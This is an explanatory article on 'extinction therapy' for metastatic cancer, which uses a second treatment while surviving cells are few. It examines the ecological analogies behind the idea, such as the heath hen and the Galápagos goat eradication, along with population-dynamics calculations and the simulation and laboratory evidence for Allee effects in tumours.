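# Extinction therapy: striking a population again while it is small

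## What is extinction therapy, and what ideas does it rest on?

Extinction therapy is a proposed way of curing cancers that shrink under treatment but later return. A doctor gives the patient a sequence of different treatments, switching to the next before any relapse shows. The first treatment, or first strike, greatly reduces the number of cancer cells without eliminating them. The second strike, a different treatment, follows while the surviving cells are still few, and more strikes may come after it. Some researchers call the approach two-strike or multi-strike therapy. The idea comes from the biology of extinction, where species have dwindled under one pressure and then died out under another. The approach is still experimental. *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* (Patil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists three small clinical trials, one each in a soft-tissue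 cancer, prostate cancer and breast cancer.

### Treating until relapse

A metastatic cancer has spread from where it began to other parts of the body. Surgeons can rarely remove all of it, so doctors rely on drugs that reach every site through the blood. They usually give a drug, or a fixed set of drugs, at the maximum tolerated dose, the largest a patient can take without unacceptable harm. They continue while the tumour shrinks or holds steady, and change treatment at "progression", when scans or blood tests show that the cancer is growing again.

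The early results are often excellent, and some drugs produce a complete remission, in which doctors can find no tumour. But a CT or MRI scan can't show a cancer until it contains several billion cells, according to ecancer's *Therapeutic strategies based on evolutionary principles may improve patient outcomes*, a statement from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. A patient in remission may therefore still have a great many cancer cells. Those that resist the drug keep dividing and eventually form a tumour on which the drug has little effect. The patient receives a different treatment only after this happens.

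Gatenby, Zhang and Brown (2019) noted in *First Strike–Second Strike Strategies in Metastatic Cancer* that a gram of tumour can hold up to a billion cells, and that many metastatic cancers weigh well over 100 grams in total. They compared this population of something like a hundred billion cells, in size and diversity, to all the mice in the world. In a population that large, some cells probably resist a given drug before the patient takes the first dose. Raising the dose does not solve this, because the drugs also poison normal cells that the patient needs to survive.

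### The 2019 proposal

Three Moffitt researchers, the physicians Gatenby and Zhang and the evolutionary biologist Brown, suggested that the available drugs might already be good enough for many metastatic cancers, and that the problem was how doctors used them. They argued that doctors should stop relying on the first drug and turn to different ones as soon as it produces a remission.

Gatenby and colleagues used metastatic prostate cancer as their worked example. The standard first treatment is androgen deprivation therapy, which cuts off the male hormones that most prostate cancers need. Doctors track its effect by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood that rises and falls with the amount of tumour. PSA often drops to normal, and doctors then continue the treatment until PSA climbs and the tumour visibly grows. Gatenby and colleagues argued that the cells still alive when PSA reaches normal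 are the resistant ones, so continuing the same treatment is unlikely to reduce them further. Waiting also means that the next drug is used against a larger population than at the nadir, the smallest size a population reaches before it starts to recover.

They proposed adding twelve weeks of abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of male hormones, as soon as the tumour has shrunk as far as it will, followed by six cycles of docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug. The original hormone treatment would continue throughout, whereas in Moffitt's plain-language statement doctors stop the first drug. In both versions, the essential step is to start a new treatment early. Ideally, it should differ from the first drug both in how it kills cells and in how cells become resistant to it. Docetaxel meets that condition more clearly than abiraterone, which, like the original treatment, acts on the hormone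 supply.

Under the proposal, doctors would change two habits. One is the habit of continuing a successful drug until it fails. They would instead switch treatments when the drug has had its greatest effect, with no sign that anything is wrong. In Moffitt Cancer Center's *New Study Views Cancer Treatment as a Game*, Gatenby defended this change by arguing that a physician who waits for progression cedes control to the cancer.

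The other habit is to treat only cancer that can be measured. A second strike is given when scans show no cancer, so the doctor cannot see whether it is working, and the patient accepts the side effects of another drug without knowing whether any cancer remains. Drug testing is also an obstacle, because regulators approve most cancer drugs based on trials in patients with measurable, usually advanced disease. A drug that is useful only against small remnants would do badly in such a trial.

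Gatenby and colleagues pointed to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer of young people, as one precedent for treating cancer that is too small to detect. When surgeons removed an apparently localised tumour and did nothing more, about 80% of children developed lethal metastases within two years. Chemotherapy after the operation reduced the proportion to as low as 10%. Gatenby and colleagues interpreted the surgery as a first strike and the chemotherapy as a second, and saw the long sequence of drugs that cures most childhood leukaemia in the same way. The osteosarcoma figures show that drugs can clear undetectable tumours, but not that those tumours were already close to dying out, because ordinary cell killing would give the same result.

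Extinction therapy differs from combination therapy, which gives drugs at the same time, and from conventional sequential therapy, which gives them one after another and switches only after the first has visibly failed. A patient on extinction therapy might receive the same drugs in the same order as one on conventional sequential therapy, but would switch sooner, while the population is small.

### Borrowing from extinct species

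More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, including many that were more numerous and more widely scattered than the cells of any cancer. Gatenby and colleagues contrasted two kinds of extinction. In a mass extinction, a single overwhelming event destroys a whole group, as the meteor impact destroyed the dinosaurs. Treatment at the maximum tolerated dose is similar and has the same drawback, because the drugs also kill normal cells, just as the impact killed many species other than dinosaurs. In a background extinction, one species dies out while its neighbours survive. Typically, some pressure reduces a large population to a few isolated groups, which are then killed off by troubles that the original population would have survived. Their main example was the heath hen of North America, which hunters and settlers reduced to one island colony before fire, hard winters and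 disease struck.

The language of strikes came from David Raup, a palaeontologist at the University of Chicago. In his 1991 book on extinction, Raup described hunting as the first strike against the heath hen and disease as the second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clues to Extinction of the Species* (1991). He also used the "gambler's ruin", a result from probability theory. The smaller a gambler's pot, the sooner a run of bad luck empties it, and small populations are exposed to bad luck in the same way.

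Others had carried such ideas into cancer research before 2019. In 2014, Kirill Korolev, Joao Xavier and Jeff Gore proposed that doctors think of cancer cells as an endangered species. According to MIT News' *Yeast studies suggest alternative cancer approach* (2014), they reasoned that cancer cells may need a minimum population to grow, so a treatment could work by shrinking the population below that minimum or by raising the minimum. Gore's laboratory had found that yeast populations could adapt to stress if they had time but collapsed under a sudden shock, and the three concluded that cancer should be hit hard. The physicist Robert Austin was less hopeful. He and his colleagues had run an experiment with bacteria in a complex environment, and drug resistance eventually emerged even when they started with only 100 cells. That result is strong evidence against leaving a small population alone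 to grow, but weaker evidence against striking it again straight away.

A year later Walther, Maley and colleagues compared tumours with species in the fossil record. ASU News' *Learning from extinction* explains that they considered background extinction the better guide for medicine, because treatment aims to destroy one kind of cell and spare the rest. They described many extinctions as a "press", a long period of stress that weakens a species, followed by a "pulse", an abrupt event that kills it. The 2019 proposal nearly reversed this order, with the heaviest blow first and possibly lighter ones after it. It also turned a general comparison into a schedule that a clinic could follow.

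Raup's views fit the comparison less well than the borrowed vocabulary suggests. In *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, Raup (1995) rejected the division between mass and background extinction. The five great mass extinctions account for only about 4% of all species lost in the past 600 million years, and the record shows a continuous range from small episodes to huge ones. Raup compared the division to the arbitrary wind speed that separates a hurricane from a lesser storm. Raup also held that a widespread species dies out only under a shock outside its normal experience that arrives too fast and too broadly for it to adapt or escape. This view is hard to square with the "subtle" and "undramatic" losses on which the 2019 plan was modelled, though it does favour striking with something unfamiliar. The medical argument against a single overwhelming blow rests on the toxicity of the drugs,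 so it does not depend on the fossil record.

### Evolutionary rescue and the U-shaped curve

After a first strike, a population usually recovers through evolutionary rescue, in which resistant variants spread before the population dies out. The second strike is meant to prevent this. Conservation biologists, who first used the term, hope for rescue, while oncologists hope to prevent it. The variants need not be genetic. In *Eradicating Metastatic Cancer and the Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Anthropocene Extinctions*, Gatenby, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to feral goats in the Galápagos Islands that learned to flee from hunters' helicopters. They argued that repeating the original strike is futile once the survivors are resistant.

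On a graph of numbers against time, rescue traces a U. The total falls while the drug kills the sensitive cells, and rises again as the resistant ones multiply. The default values in the model of Patil and colleagues give a convenient example. The tumour begins with a million sensitive cells and 100 cells that resist the first drug. Sensitive cells divide at a rate of 1.0 per day and die at a rate of 0.1, and the drug adds a further death rate of 2.0, so their numbers shrink at a rate of 1.1 per day. Resistant cells divide at only 0.5 per day and die at 0.1, so they grow at 0.4. If competition between cells is left out, the total after *t* days is

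N(t) = 1,000,000 × e^(−1.1t) + 100 × e^(0.4t)

The tumour reaches its nadir of about 2,100 cells on about day 7 and is back to a million by about day 23. Human tumours take far longer to shrink and regrow, but the curve has the same shape.

The tumour passes through every size above the nadir twice on this curve, once while shrinking and once while regrowing. At 10,000 cells, about nineteen in twenty are still sensitive to the drug on the way down, but almost all are resistant on the way back up. A doctor who could count the cells would still need to know whether the tumour was shrinking or growing to tell whether most of them were sensitive.

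Several terms describe the cells that cause the rescue:

- **Standing variation** means resistant variants that are already present when a strike begins, such as the 100 cells in the example. Other variants arise by mutation afterwards. The model sets that rate at 2.5 per million cells per day.
- **The cost of resistance** is the slower growth that a resistant variant suffers when the strike it resists is absent. A cell that spends energy on a defence has less to spend on dividing. In the example the cost halves the birth rate, so that without any drug the sensitive cells would outgrow the resistant ones.
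- **Cross-resistance** occurs when one change protects against both strikes. A cell might, for instance, produce more of a molecular pump that expels two different drugs.

This example doesn't fit every definition of extinction therapy. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, describes each strike as arriving before resistance to the previous one develops, which would leave the earlier drugs available for later use. But at the lowest point of the curve above, nearly three-quarters of the cells already resist the first drug, so a switch at that point comes before the relapse is visible but well after resistant cells have begun to take over.

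### Being few, and being vulnerable

Chance variation in births and deaths, called demographic stochasticity, is much more likely to wipe out a small population than a large one. If each animal independently has a 50% chance of dying before it breeds, a group of three has a one in eight chance of dying out without offspring. For a group of a thousand, the chance is practically zero.

The size of this effect in a tumour follows from a short calculation. Take one cell whose descendants divide at rate *b* and die at rate *d*, with *b* larger than *d*, and let *q* be the probability that the whole lineage eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either a death, with probability d/(b + d), or a division, with probability b/(b + d). A death ends the lineage. A division leaves two cells, and both of their lineages must then die out, which has probability q². So

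q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b, and the second is correct when births outpace deaths. If *n* cells start independent lineages, the chance that every lineage dies out is (d/b)^n.

The resistant cells in the example have b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, so a single cell's lineage dies out with probability 0.2. The probability that all lineages die out is 0.04 for two cells, 0.008 for three, and about one in ten million for ten. The tumour at its nadir contains roughly 1,500 resistant cells, and the probability that they all die out by chance is negligible. Although the first drug has destroyed 99.8% of the tumour, the remainder is almost certain to survive if nothing else changes.

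Advocates of extinction therapy answer that small groups of cancer cells also grow less well. In an Allee effect, individuals do worse when there are few of them, so the population grows more slowly or shrinks. Fish in a small shoal, for example, have less protection from predators. A small group of tumour cells may be unable to produce a signal strong enough to attract new blood vessels. The 2020 model by Gatenby and colleagues includes a factor for this effect, which in its simplest form multiplies the growth rate by 1 − A/N, where *N* is the number of cells and *A* is a threshold. If A is 100, a group of 1,000 cells grows at 90% of its normal rate, a group of 100 stays the same size, and a group of 50 shrinks without any treatment.

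Biologists call an Allee effect strong if the population shrinks once it falls below some threshold size, and weak if its growth only slows when it is small. Gerlee, Altrock and colleagues (2022), in *Autocrine signaling can explain the emergence of Allee effects*, showed mathematically that either kind can arise when cancer cells stimulate one another with a growth factor they produce. The laboratory cultures in *Cancer cell population growth kinetics at low densities* showed the weak kind, which delays recovery but has no threshold. Gatenby and colleagues also cited experiments in which mice injected with more cancer cells were more likely to develop tumours. This hints at an Allee effect, but the formula (d/b)^n predicts the same pattern without one, since more cells mean more chances for one lineage to survive.

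The minimum viable population is the size below which a population will probably die out. Conservationists estimate it to keep a species above it, and an oncologist would like to push a tumour below it. This minimum depends on circumstances as much as on the species. The resistant cells in the example have no minimum, because even a lone cell will probably found a lasting lineage. If a new treatment raised their death rate to 99% of their birth rate, any group of fewer than 69 cells would be more likely to die out than to survive. Gatenby and colleagues noted that in a treated cancer the minimum applies to each isolated colony, not to the total number of cells. Where cells depend on their neighbours, a hundred colonies of ten cells are therefore much easier to eliminate than one colony of a thousand.

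A first strike reduces a population's variety as well as its size. For wild species, *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* argues that births and deaths usually matter more immediately than genetics in setting the minimum viable population. In a tumour facing a new drug, the loss of variety may matter more, because a small population is less likely to contain a cell that resists the new drug. The model of Patil and colleagues begins with another 100 cells that resist the second drug but are sensitive to the first. By the nadir, the first drug has reduced their expected number to far below one. The 1,500 survivors that resist the first drug are sensitive to the second, which kills them much faster than they can divide.

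The cells that survive the first drug can escape the second only if one of them acquires resistance to it as well. At the model's mutation rate, 1,500 cells produce such a mutant about once in 260 days, while a tumour that has grown back to a million cells produces two or three every day. Cross-resistance would remove the advantage of striking while the population is small, because the survivors of the first drug would already be resistant to the second.

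## Did species that humans wiped out really fall to a second, different blow?

Advocates of extinction therapy rely on three cases: the heath hen, the passenger pigeon and the feral goats of the Galápagos Islands. In *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, Artzy-Randrup, Epstein and colleagues (2021) generalized from such extinctions that the pressure that finishes off a species is nearly always different from the one that first reduced it, and would often have done little to the original large population. Conservationists' histories fit this rule to varying degrees. The goats come closest, although hunters used rifles as their main weapon throughout.

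### The heath hen

The heath hen was an eastern form of the prairie chicken, a ground-nesting grouse. Tens of thousands lived along the Atlantic coast of the United States at the start of the nineteenth century, according to *Low genetic variation in the Heath Hen prior to extinction* (Johnson and Dunn, 2006). People hunted them for food, and settlements spread over their habitat. Lawmakers began to protect the bird in the 1790s, but the penalties were minor, and any town in Massachusetts could vote to suspend the law, according to *The Life and Death of the Heath Hen* (Kamm, 2015). By 1870 none remained on the mainland, and the only lasting colony left was on the island of Martha's Vineyard.

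Sources disagree about how small that colony was. Gatenby and colleagues wrote in 2019 that just 50 birds were left in 1870. The earliest count in Kamm's history is the ornithologist William Brewster's 1890 estimate of 120 to 200. All About Birds' *Can We Learn From the History of the Heath Hen?* gives a count of 50 for 1908. The 2019 paper may have misdated a later low to 1870.

The date matters because the colony collapsed and recovered more than once. Fire swept the island in 1894, and afterward a sportsman who had flushed a hundred birds the previous autumn could not flush five. Collectors were soon paying $30 or more for a skin, while the fine for poaching was $20. After another fire, an estimate in 1907 put the population below 80. Massachusetts, which had already closed the hunting season, set aside a reserve that year. The colony grew to about 300 by 1910 and to nearly 2,000 by 1915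 or 1916.

In May 1916 a gale drove a fire across the interior of the island. Wardens had kept smaller fires out of the reserve, which let dry fuel build up, according to Revive & Restore's *About the Heath Hen*. Unusual numbers of goshawks, a large hawk, arrived the following winter, and by 1917 fewer than 100 heath hens were alive. The population recovered again, to more than 400 in 1920. A run of cold, wet breeding seasons followed, along with blackhead, a parasitic disease of poultry. Males also came to outnumber females, perhaps because females stayed on their nests during fires. By 1928 a single male remained, and observers last saw it in March 1932.

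Part of the comparison with cancer holds up well. Fires, hawks and bad springs helped to destroy a species that hunters had reduced to one place, and these local troubles could not have destroyed it when it ranged from Massachusetts to Virginia. But the birds' small numbers did not doom them. The colony grew from about 80 to nearly 2,000 in nine years, doubling roughly every two years, so it was above its minimum viable population as long as people protected it. The 1916 fire also struck near the peak of a recovery, whereas an oncologist would strike when the tumor was smallest. And the colony had already been through at least two earlier fires.

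Kamm thought that confinement to a single island doomed the heath hen more surely than hunting did, because no birds elsewhere could restock the island. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues made a similar point about wild species in general. Separate groups have good and bad years at different times, while a species reduced to one group is fully exposed to every bad year. A patient's scattered metastases resemble the old mainland flocks more than the island colony. Losing the local blood supply might kill one cluster of cells and leave the others untouched, so a second strike in medicine has to reach all of them. Gatenby and colleagues accepted that the heath hen's misfortunes were random, but argued that doctors have the advantage of choosing how to strike.

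Museum specimens provide some evidence on whether a first strike also reduces a population's genetic variety. Johnson and Dunn read a stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which birds inherit from their mothers, in 21 heath hens collected in the 1890s and found only four versions. The chance that two birds picked at random carried different versions was 0.36, against at least 0.84 in modern prairie chickens from Kansas, Nebraska, Minnesota and Missouri. One would expect low variety in such a small population, but the comparison was with other prairie chickens, not with heath hens from before the collapse. There is more direct evidence of a loss from Wisconsin, where the same measure fell from 0.90 to 0.64 over about fifty years while the number of prairie chickens fell by 73%.

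The heath hen's low genetic diversity did not prevent its twentyfold rebound after the 1890s. Diversity might have mattered more against an unfamiliar disease such as blackhead, but the DNA evidence can't show whether it did, because the stretch examined does not code for any protein.

### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon of North America numbered three to five billion before its decline in the nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues treated mass hunting and the clearing of hardwood forests as a first strike, which broke the species into ever smaller flocks. The birds needed large flocks to avoid predators and to find food and breeding sites, so each loss made the next more likely. Biologists call this process an extinction vortex.

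This account includes an Allee effect but no separate second blow like the fire on Martha's Vineyard. The original decline made the pigeons more vulnerable, and the hunting went on. Revive & Restore's *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity* (2017) describes a species hunted "down to the very last bird". Audubon (2014) blames hunting, disrupted nesting areas and habitat loss, and Scientific American's *3 Billion to Zero* suggests that forest clearance and hunting together caused the collapse. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves considered it practically impossible to say which pressure caused the final extinction. If they are right, the case cannot show that the last pressure differed from the first.

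A doctor who copied how the pigeon was wiped out would keep giving the first drug. That fails in cancer because resistant cells take over, but there is no sign in these histories that some pigeons could withstand hunting and passed that ability to their offspring. Without such evolutionary rescue, the hunters had no need to change methods.

The passenger pigeon also had surprisingly little genetic diversity for a species that numbered in the billions. In the simplest theory, neutral diversity, meaning genetic differences that don't affect survival or breeding, should rise in proportion to the number of individuals. Richard Lewontin noticed more than fifty years ago that it does not, as Roberts (2015) explains in *Lewontin's Paradox Resolved?*, and the pigeon is an extreme example.

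One explanation for the passenger pigeon's rapid extinction is that the species had not always been abundant. *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* combined ancient DNA with models of the bird's habitat and concluded that its numbers had swung dramatically, which could have left it more vulnerable to hunting. Repeated lows would also have reduced its genetic diversity. Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, arguing that the large population was itself the cause of the low diversity. Natural selection works efficiently in huge populations, so useful mutations spread quickly and harmful ones disappear. Neighbouring stretches of DNA spread or disappear with them, and neutral variants are lost as a result. From the genomes of four birds, Murray and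 colleagues concluded that the species had few ways to respond to human pressure.

On either explanation, the pigeon population was huge but had little genetic variety, which makes it a poor model for a large and diverse cancer. The reasoning about tumours still holds because it depends on rare mutations, not average diversity. If one cell in a million resists a drug, a hundred billion cells include about a hundred thousand resistant ones, however alike the rest are.

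### The Galápagos goats

The Galápagos goats were the only one of these three populations that people set out to destroy, and Gatenby and colleagues called the eradication a close analogy to cancer therapy. In their 2020 account, sharpshooters in trucks and helicopters killed about 90% of the goats. The survivors fled the helicopters into the forest and began to breed. Rangers then released "Judas goats", sterilised females coated with hormones and fitted with radio trackers. Because goats are sociable, these females joined the surviving groups, and hunters followed the signal and shot their companions. The last goats died in 2005.

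The people who ran the eradication described three main campaigns, each using a different mix of methods. Campbell, Donlan and colleagues (2004) report in *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador* that hunters worked on foot from 1971 on Pinta, the smallest of the three islands. By 1979 the hunters had reported more than 41,000 kills, though they may have inflated the total. They hunted less as goats became scarce, and officials wrongly declared the island clear in 1985 and 1990. Better-trained hunters returned in 1999 with 28 Judas goats and shot 65 goats in two trips. Later searches found no more of the original population. Campbell and colleagues blamed the earlier failures entirely on a lack of monitoring. They believed that more hunting when goats became rare would probably have cleared the island much sooner.

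Santiago is about ten times the size of Pinta. Hunters there killed 53,782 goats between December 2001 and January 2004, using dogs, rifles and corrals, according to Hughes (2012), in *Galápagos Monday*. Helicopter crews followed for three months, after which 98.5% of the goats were gone. Killing the remaining 1,174 took from June 2004 to November 2005 and used 213 Judas goats. Cruz, Carrion and colleagues (2009), in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos*, put the cost of the campaign at about $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats accounted for $2.0 million of that, or $2,000 each, compared with roughly $50 for each of the others. The team spent another $467,064 on checking that none remained.

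On Isabela, helicopter crews did most of the killing from the start. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011), in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*, counted the goats killed by each method on the two larger islands:

| Method | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ground hunting | 66,213 (83%) | 2,637 (4%) |
| Helicopter hunting | 12,192 (15%) | 55,657 (89%) |
| Judas goat operations | 1,174 (1%) | 4,524 (7%) |
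| Total | 79,579 | 62,818 |

Hunters shot the last goat on northern Isabela in December 2005, but in 2011 goats still lived on southern Isabela and two other islands in the archipelago. People had also repeatedly put goats back on islands that hunters had cleared. Some fishermen threatened to do this to gain leverage in disputes over fishing permits.

The Judas goats changed how hunters found the survivors more than how they killed them. One project member, quoted by National Geographic, described flying around in an expensive helicopter without finding any goats. Once the Judas goats were in place on Isabela, crews tracked them entirely by helicopter and shot the goats they found. About a quarter of the goats killed during this stage were not with a Judas goat, so Gatenby and colleagues exaggerated when they called further helicopter hunting "futile". It had become slow and costly because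 the remaining goats were hard to find.

A drug in the bloodstream can act on cancer cells that doctors haven't located, but it has to kill cells that survived the previous drug and may be resistant, a problem hunters never had with goats and bullets. The closest medical equivalent of a Judas goat would be a test that located the hidden cells, and doctors have to deliver the second strike without one.

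Goats also acquired their "resistance" by surviving an attack, whereas a large tumour usually contains some resistant cells before treatment begins. Eradication teams could therefore try to prevent this resistance. On Raoul Island, where survivors became extremely wary, one expert advised killing as many goats as possible "quickly and quietly", according to *Eradication of feral goats from small islands*. The hunters sent to Pinta in 1999 trained to let no goat escape, and no goat they targeted escaped. The managers brought in Judas goats from other islands to avoid alarming Pinta's own goats by capturing some of them.

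The timing on Isabela supports the cancer proposal better than its advocates realised. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues wrote that the method changed as the surviving population grew, which would make the change a response to relapse. But Carrion and colleagues reported that the managers switched in January 2005 because few goats were left, and the team had already developed the new technique on Santiago. No comparable island shows what would have happened if they had continued with helicopters alone, and Pinta suggests that persisting with the original method might also have worked.

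### Populations that came back

Advocates chose these cases because they ended in extinction, or something close to it, so the cases cannot show how often a depleted population dies out. To estimate that, researchers would have to list every population that fell below some size, such as 100 animals, count how many recovered, and record which ones suffered a new kind of blow while they were small. Neither the 2019 proposal nor the examples of recovery below provide such an estimate.

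Some species have come back from fewer animals than the heath hen had in 1907. The black-footed ferret fell to about 18 individuals, the whooping crane to about 14, and the northern elephant seal to about 10 to 30. *Genomic signatures of near-extinction and rebirth of the crested ibis* traces the recovering ibis populations to the last wild birds, found in 1981, and compares the species with seven other bird species that conservationists rescued.

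Recovery can also be temporary. Illinois had millions of greater prairie chickens in the mid-nineteenth century, 2,000 in 1962 and 46 in 1998, according to *Genetic rescue, the greater prairie chicken and the problem of conservation reliance*. Conservationists brought in birds from neighbouring states, and numbers rose enough for textbooks to present the case as a success. The population then declined again, and observers counted only 73 males in 2011.

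Attempts to remove invasive animals are a fairer sample than famous extinctions, because researchers also report the failures. *Feral goat eradications on islands* found that hunters often failed because they did not detect and remove the last survivors. A small group of goats can multiply quickly. Someone released goats on Pinta in about 1959, and by 1971 the island had at least 20,000.

Unlike tumours, most of the species that recovered had conservationists protecting them. But a drug-resistant cancer cell is in much the same position as a bird after a hunting ban, since the pressure that killed its neighbours no longer affects it. Like Austin's experiment with bacteria, the recoveries show the risk of leaving a small population alone. They give little reason to doubt a prompt second strike, because people were trying to save these species when their numbers were lowest.

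## How could a weak second strike finish what a strong first strike could not?

In 2020 Gatenby and colleagues built a computer simulation of a tumour that let them vary the timing of the second strike, which nobody can do with a historical extinction. They applied a strong first drug, then a weak second strike at different times. A second strike that killed only a fifth of the remaining cells could eliminate the tumour if it came at the right time. This result depends heavily on how the simulation treats very small groups of cells.

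### How the simulation works

Every simulated cell has a trait, a number that measures its resistance to the first drug. The drug kills only cells whose trait is below 0.4, and kills them faster the further below they are. Resistance lowers the division rate from 1.0 per day for the most sensitive cells to 0.2 for the most resistant. Even without a drug, all cells die at a rate of 0.1 per day.

When a cell divides, each daughter's trait differs slightly from the mother's, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average trait before treatment is about 0.15, so an average cell would need a jump of more than twelve standard deviations to produce an immune daughter in one division, which practically never happens. Resistance therefore comes from variation already present in the population, or builds up in small steps over many divisions.

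Births and deaths occur one at a time and at random, so two identical tumours under identical treatment can end differently. The program adds up the rates of every possible event, then draws one random number to set the waiting time and another to pick the cell and its fate. A thousand cells that each divide at a rate of 0.5 per day and die at 0.1 per day produce about 600 events a day, or one every two and a half minutes.

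The average growth rate per cell is

r × (1 − N/K) × [1 − (A + a)/(N + a)] − D

Here *r* is the birth rate minus the natural death rate, and *N* is the number of cells. The first bracket slows growth as the tumour approaches its carrying capacity *K*, the largest population the available space and nutrients can support. Gatenby and colleagues set *K* at 10,000 cells. The second bracket represents the Allee effect. A positive *A* is the threshold of a strong Allee effect, and a negative *A* with a large enough *a* gives a weak one. Both brackets reduce births, so crowding and isolation stop cells from dividing but do not kill them. *D* is the death rate that the drug adds.

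Before any treatment, the program simulates the growth of a mixed group of 200 cells until the distribution of traits stabilises. Fast-dividing cells outcompete the others, and they are sensitive to the first drug, so most of the tumour is vulnerable when treatment begins.

### Three schedules

In the first run, the simulated patient received only the first drug. It killed about 90% of the cells, enough for Gatenby and colleagues to count the tumour as undetectable. The slow-dividing resistant cells then had far less competition for space and multiplied, which ecologists call competitive release. The tumour returned, and continuing the drug made no difference.

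In the second run, a second strike came when the relapse became visible and removed 40% of the cells at once, regardless of their trait. The tumour briefly became undetectable again and then regrew, because by then most of its cells had traits of around 0.4 and the first drug had little effect on them.

In the third run, the second strike came as soon as the tumour became undetectable, and the tumour died out. The paper gives this strike's strength as 40% in one place and 20% in another, but either way it was no stronger than the one that failed when given at relapse. Most of the surviving cells were still sensitive to the first drug, which continued to kill them.

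Unlike a real drug, the simulated second strike acts once, in an instant, and no cell can resist it. The first drug continues after the strike, so these runs test adding a single extra strike to a treatment that is still working.

### Moving the second strike

Gatenby and colleagues then fixed the second strike at 20% and changed its timing. They also changed the Allee effect, setting a threshold of 15 cells.

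| When the 20% strike came | What happened |
|---|---|
| At the start, together with the first drug | Of 15 tumours, 2 died out, 9 relapsed later than they would have without it, and 4 relapsed sooner |
| While the tumour was shrinking | Every tumour died out |
| Near the nadir | Relapse came later, sometimes by several years |
| After regrowth had begun | The strike was ineffective |

The researchers had expected the nadir to be the best time to strike, but it was not. When they strengthened the Allee effect, strikes at the nadir also eliminated every tumour, while strikes after regrowth began still failed.

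The poor result for simultaneous treatment is weak evidence about real combination therapy, in which both drugs go on acting for weeks or months. Here the second drug acted once, on a full-sized tumour, and removing 2,000 cells from a population of 10,000 mainly makes room for the others to divide. The sample was also small. Two successes in 15 tumours are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%.

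Patil and colleagues explained that an early strike did better than one at the nadir because the tumour then spends longer at sizes where it could easily die out. The first drug continues, so removing a fifth of the cells early makes the tumour about a fifth smaller at every later point. A strike during regrowth comes too late because the tumour is by then larger and more resistant.

### Why a fifth was enough

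Lowering the nadir by 20% does not normally matter. In the example from the first section, which has no Allee effect, a 20% cut would leave 1,200 of the 1,500 resistant cells, and the chance that all their lineages would die out would still be practically zero.

Patil and colleagues attributed the weak strike's success to the Allee effect. Below a threshold size, even the most resistant cells die faster than they divide, so the tumour can't recover. The first drug had already brought the simulated tumours close to that threshold, and the second strike only had to push them below it.

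The arithmetic is simple for a small group of cells that the first drug no longer harms. With a threshold of 15 and no crowding, the growth equation reduces to

change in N per day = r × (N − 15)

Suppose 18 such cells remain and *r* is 0.4 per day, as for the resistant cells in the first section. Left alone, they would number about 60 after a week. A 20% cut leaves about 14, which is below the threshold, so on average the group shrinks. If it falls to 12 cells, births stop, and the cells die at a rate of 0.1 per day until they are gone in about a month. If 200 cells remain instead, the same cut leaves 160, which recover, and the strike delays the relapse by about 15 hours.

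Because births and deaths are random, the threshold does not strictly determine whether a population dies out. With a birth rate of 0.5 and a death rate of 0.1, a group of 18 cells has about a 13% chance of dying out under these rules. Removing four of those cells raises the chance to about 80%.

The first strike therefore does nearly all the killing. To bring a tumour of 10,000 cells down to 18, it must kill 99.8% of them. Killing the same percentage of a hundred billion cells would leave 200 million, and a second strike that killed 20% of those would achieve nothing unless they were scattered in tiny groups that could not help one another.

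This explanation fits the timing runs better than the three earlier runs. For those earlier runs, Gatenby and colleagues listed different values, with *A* at −3 and *a* at 100, which slow the growth of small groups but set no threshold. Under those values, a single resistant cell with the birth and death rates above has about a 79% chance of leaving no surviving descendants, compared with 20% without an Allee effect. Cutting ten cells to six raises the chance from about 4% to about 18%, so the strike helps, but extinction still depends on chance. The paper gives no success rate for the remission schedule, and the extinction it describes is weak evidence that the schedule would usually work without a threshold.

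### Do real tumours have a threshold?

Doctors can't observe an Allee effect directly in a patient, because it occurs in tumors far too small for a scan to detect. Most of the evidence comes from cells in dishes.

In *Cancer cell population growth kinetics at low densities*, researchers placed a few breast cancer cells in each of many small wells and photographed them every four hours for nearly two weeks. Groups that began with two cells grew at an average rate of 0.0067 per hour, groups of four at 0.0075, groups of ten at 0.0081, and groups of 512 or more at about 0.011. The researchers compared seven mathematical models and found that one with a weak Allee effect acting on births fitted the small groups best.

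Gatenby and colleagues took their Allee term from this work, so the two sets of numbers can go into the same formula. The table shows growth per cell as a percentage of the rate without an Allee effect, ignoring crowding and drugs.

| Number of cells | Breast cancer cultures | Simulation, first three runs | Simulation, timing runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 54% | 5% | Shrinks |
| 10 | 75% | 12% | Shrinks |
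| 100 | 96% | 52% | 85% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 91% | 99% |

Even the milder version in the simulation reduces the growth of small groups much more than was seen in the cultures. Ten cultured cells grew at three-quarters of the full rate, while ten simulated cells would grow at about an eighth of it.

The cultures may understate the effect. The researchers left out wells in which the cells died off or did not grow, which is where a threshold would have been visible. They also gave the cells plenty of food and space, and they expected the effect to be stronger in the body. But they tested only one cell line, and their data show no sign of a threshold as high as 15 cells.

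Brain tumours provide the best laboratory evidence for a threshold. Gerlee and colleagues grew cells from three patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, at six starting densities. A model with an Allee effect fitted all three lines better than one without. Two lines showed a weak effect. The third showed a strong one, with the sparsest cultures declining, as expected if there is a threshold. But its fitted division rate at very low density was 1.787 and its death rate was 1.792, so a change of less than half a percent in either number would have made the effect weak.

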